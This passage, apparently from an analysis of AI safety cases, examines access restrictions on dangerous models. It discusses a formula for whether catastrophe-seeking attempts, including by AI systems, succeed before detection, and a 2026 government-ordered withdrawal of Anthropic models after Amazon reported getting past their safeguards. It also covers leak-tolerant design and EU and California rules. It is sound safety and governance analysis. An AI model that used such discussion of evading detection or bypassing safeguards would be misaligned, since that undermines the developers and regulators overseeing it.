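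*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* states the general rule that periodic monitoring can't protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. In that case, the developer has to prevent the action or slow it down. It could keep blocking the few requests that have almost no defensive use, such as requests for worms, or limit how much a newly issued key can do in its first days. For actions it can't prevent or slow down, it should assume that a leak would do its full harm, however quickly it responds.

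The 2024 framework gives a formula for the chance that a serious attempt to cause harm succeeds before the developer first catches one and withdraws its systems completely. If each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being caught first, that chance is *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* at 2% and *c* at 18%, it is 10%. If attackers work faster, so that more of them finish before anyone notices, *s* and *c* might both be 10%, and the chance rises to 50%. Clymer and colleagues devised the formula for AI systems that try to cause a catastrophe, and they warn that attempts aren't really independent, because an attacker who escapes notice learns from the experience.

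### The June 2026 directive

The best public evidence on how fast a developer can withdraw a widely used model comes from 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The night before, Amazon had told officials that it could get past the models' safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the timeline, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the government's letter.

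| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model |
| 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, the government calls and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The evidence for the 90-minute figure is weaker than for the rest. The figure comes from an unnamed source at Anthropic in the Axios report and a person familiar with the company in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and these may be the same person. Anthropic's public statement doesn't mention it. White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive refused. The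 letter is well established, since a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline. Withdrawal took about four and a half hours from the written order and nine from the call. Anthropic spent part of that time arguing with officials, so the technical work may have taken much less. A developer should therefore measure the time it takes to decide on a withdrawal separately from the time it takes to carry it out.

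The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within an evening. That is fast enough to interrupt a weapons project that takes months, but too slow to stop the three-hour break-in. It also shows that a developer can cut off a particular group only if its records identify the group's members. Anthropic had no effective way to verify its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), so it couldn't cut off only foreign nationals.

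Anthropic had withdrawn access more narrowly a few weeks earlier. The White House alleged that an organisation with access to Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Anthropic knew which organisation held that access, so it could remove one partner without affecting the others. A safety case should state whether the developer can cut off a single key, person, organisation or access path, or can only withdraw the whole model.

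Restoring access took much longer. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes about 20 days of negotiation, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a federal testing body) and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first fixes. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin to return on 1 July. If every customer loses three weeks of service when a model is withdrawn, a developer will hesitate to order a withdrawal on weak evidence, which adds to *r*. The developer is more likely to use a smaller response promptly, such as turning the classifiers back on for one partner.

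### Surviving a leak or buying time

Some engineers would design a deployment to stay acceptably safe after a leak. Others would accept that access limits will eventually fail and use them to gain time while defences improve.

Habli and colleagues demand that a system be safe outside its operating context, which supports the first position. A developer can move towards such safety by giving each group only the abilities it needs, as Anthropic did when it left the biology classifiers on for most Mythos Preview partners. Society can also make a leak less harmful. Clymer and colleagues point out in the 2025 safety case that hardening critical infrastructure, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws, makes attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do. Unlike a login requirement, this hardening still works if the weights leak.

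The ability to find and exploit flaws makes a model useful to defenders, but also dangerous if attackers get access to it. Removing that ability would make a leak harmless, but the programme would then have no purpose. Society also can't harden every hospital's computers before the next model is ready.

The US government took the second position in June. An official said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). When the models returned, however, officials attributed the decision to changes Anthropic had made to them. Neither account says how much more secure the government's systems had become. A temporary barrier needs a stated condition for removing it, or nobody can tell whether the time was well used.

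It also has to last long enough. Anthropic's record with contractors is consistent with anything from one failure every five years to six a year. At those rates, the chance of getting through a six-month head start without a failure on such a route ranges from 90% to 5%. A failure needn't end the head start, since a handful of curious contractors gain much less than a criminal group would, but a plan that works only if nothing leaks for six months is still a poor one.

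Temporary limits make the most sense for hacking, where a patch removes a flaw permanently and defenders can make measurable progress in months. Vaccines and DNA screening improve more slowly, so a short delay helps less against biological weapons. Leak-tolerant design therefore matters more there, and is easier because most partners never need the dangerous abilities. For hacking, a developer can combine the two approaches by treating the barrier as temporary and including some leaks in its estimate from the start.

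### Defenders and ordinary users

Defenders object that pessimism about access takes tools away from the people who need them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions that normal defenders ask. Technology leaders wrote to the administration that its action had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou of Sublime Security, an email security company, thought that Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that models might eventually be able to do more serious harm.

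This is a strong objection to withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak. It is weaker against a safety case that assumes some leaks, because a developer can assume three leaks and still approve the programme. The developer may even approve more partners, since it no longer needs each one to be perfect. But pessimism becomes a problem when a developer makes every input as cautious as possible. Clymer and colleagues warn in the 2025 safety case that evaluations can then raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

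A threshold for added harm also leaves out the harm that defenders prevent with the model. Habli and colleagues weigh benefits alongside risks and require an argument that no group bears only the risks. This is a useful test for trusted access, because a small hospital that can't pass the vetting gets no help from the model but would still suffer if criminals obtained it.

Stricter checks also burden honest users, who find ways around them. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care wards that require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a busy doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An access check that delays urgent work will lead to similar shortcuts, such as sharing a login during a cyberattack, and the safety case will then describe a procedure that people don't follow.

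Partners don't notice many of the checks in the rewritten claim, such as test requests on each path, false applications and an audit of server records. They do notice physical keys, repeated identity checks and data retention, which reduces their privacy. These checks are easier to justify for the unguarded version than for everyone. A developer could also track how many honest applicants it rejects and how long approval takes, and set thresholds for both. Some unfairness will remain, particularly for freelancers who have no employer to vouch for them.

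### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the treatment described here. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of their most capable models, signatories must give regulators a report that justifies accepting the model's risks and identifies the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. If the safety argument depends on an access assumption, the failure of that assumption is such a condition, so a developer that relies on vetting users should list a failure of vetting. The code also mentions possible safeguards such as limiting a model to vetted users and widening access gradually.

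California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. They must follow this framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has tested its access assumptions would find it easier to show that its statements were reasonable.

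SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Someone who uses a restricted model through a stolen key does not gain access to the weights, so the developer may not have to report it unless serious harm follows. The EU code has a wider category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days, but whether that would cover a few contractors using a key they should not have is debatable.

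Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a maximum failure rate for access checks or prescribes a test of vetting. A developer could comply with both and still rely on a claim as weak as "only vetted partners can use the unguarded model", if it reasonably believed the claim and told European regulators what would make it false.
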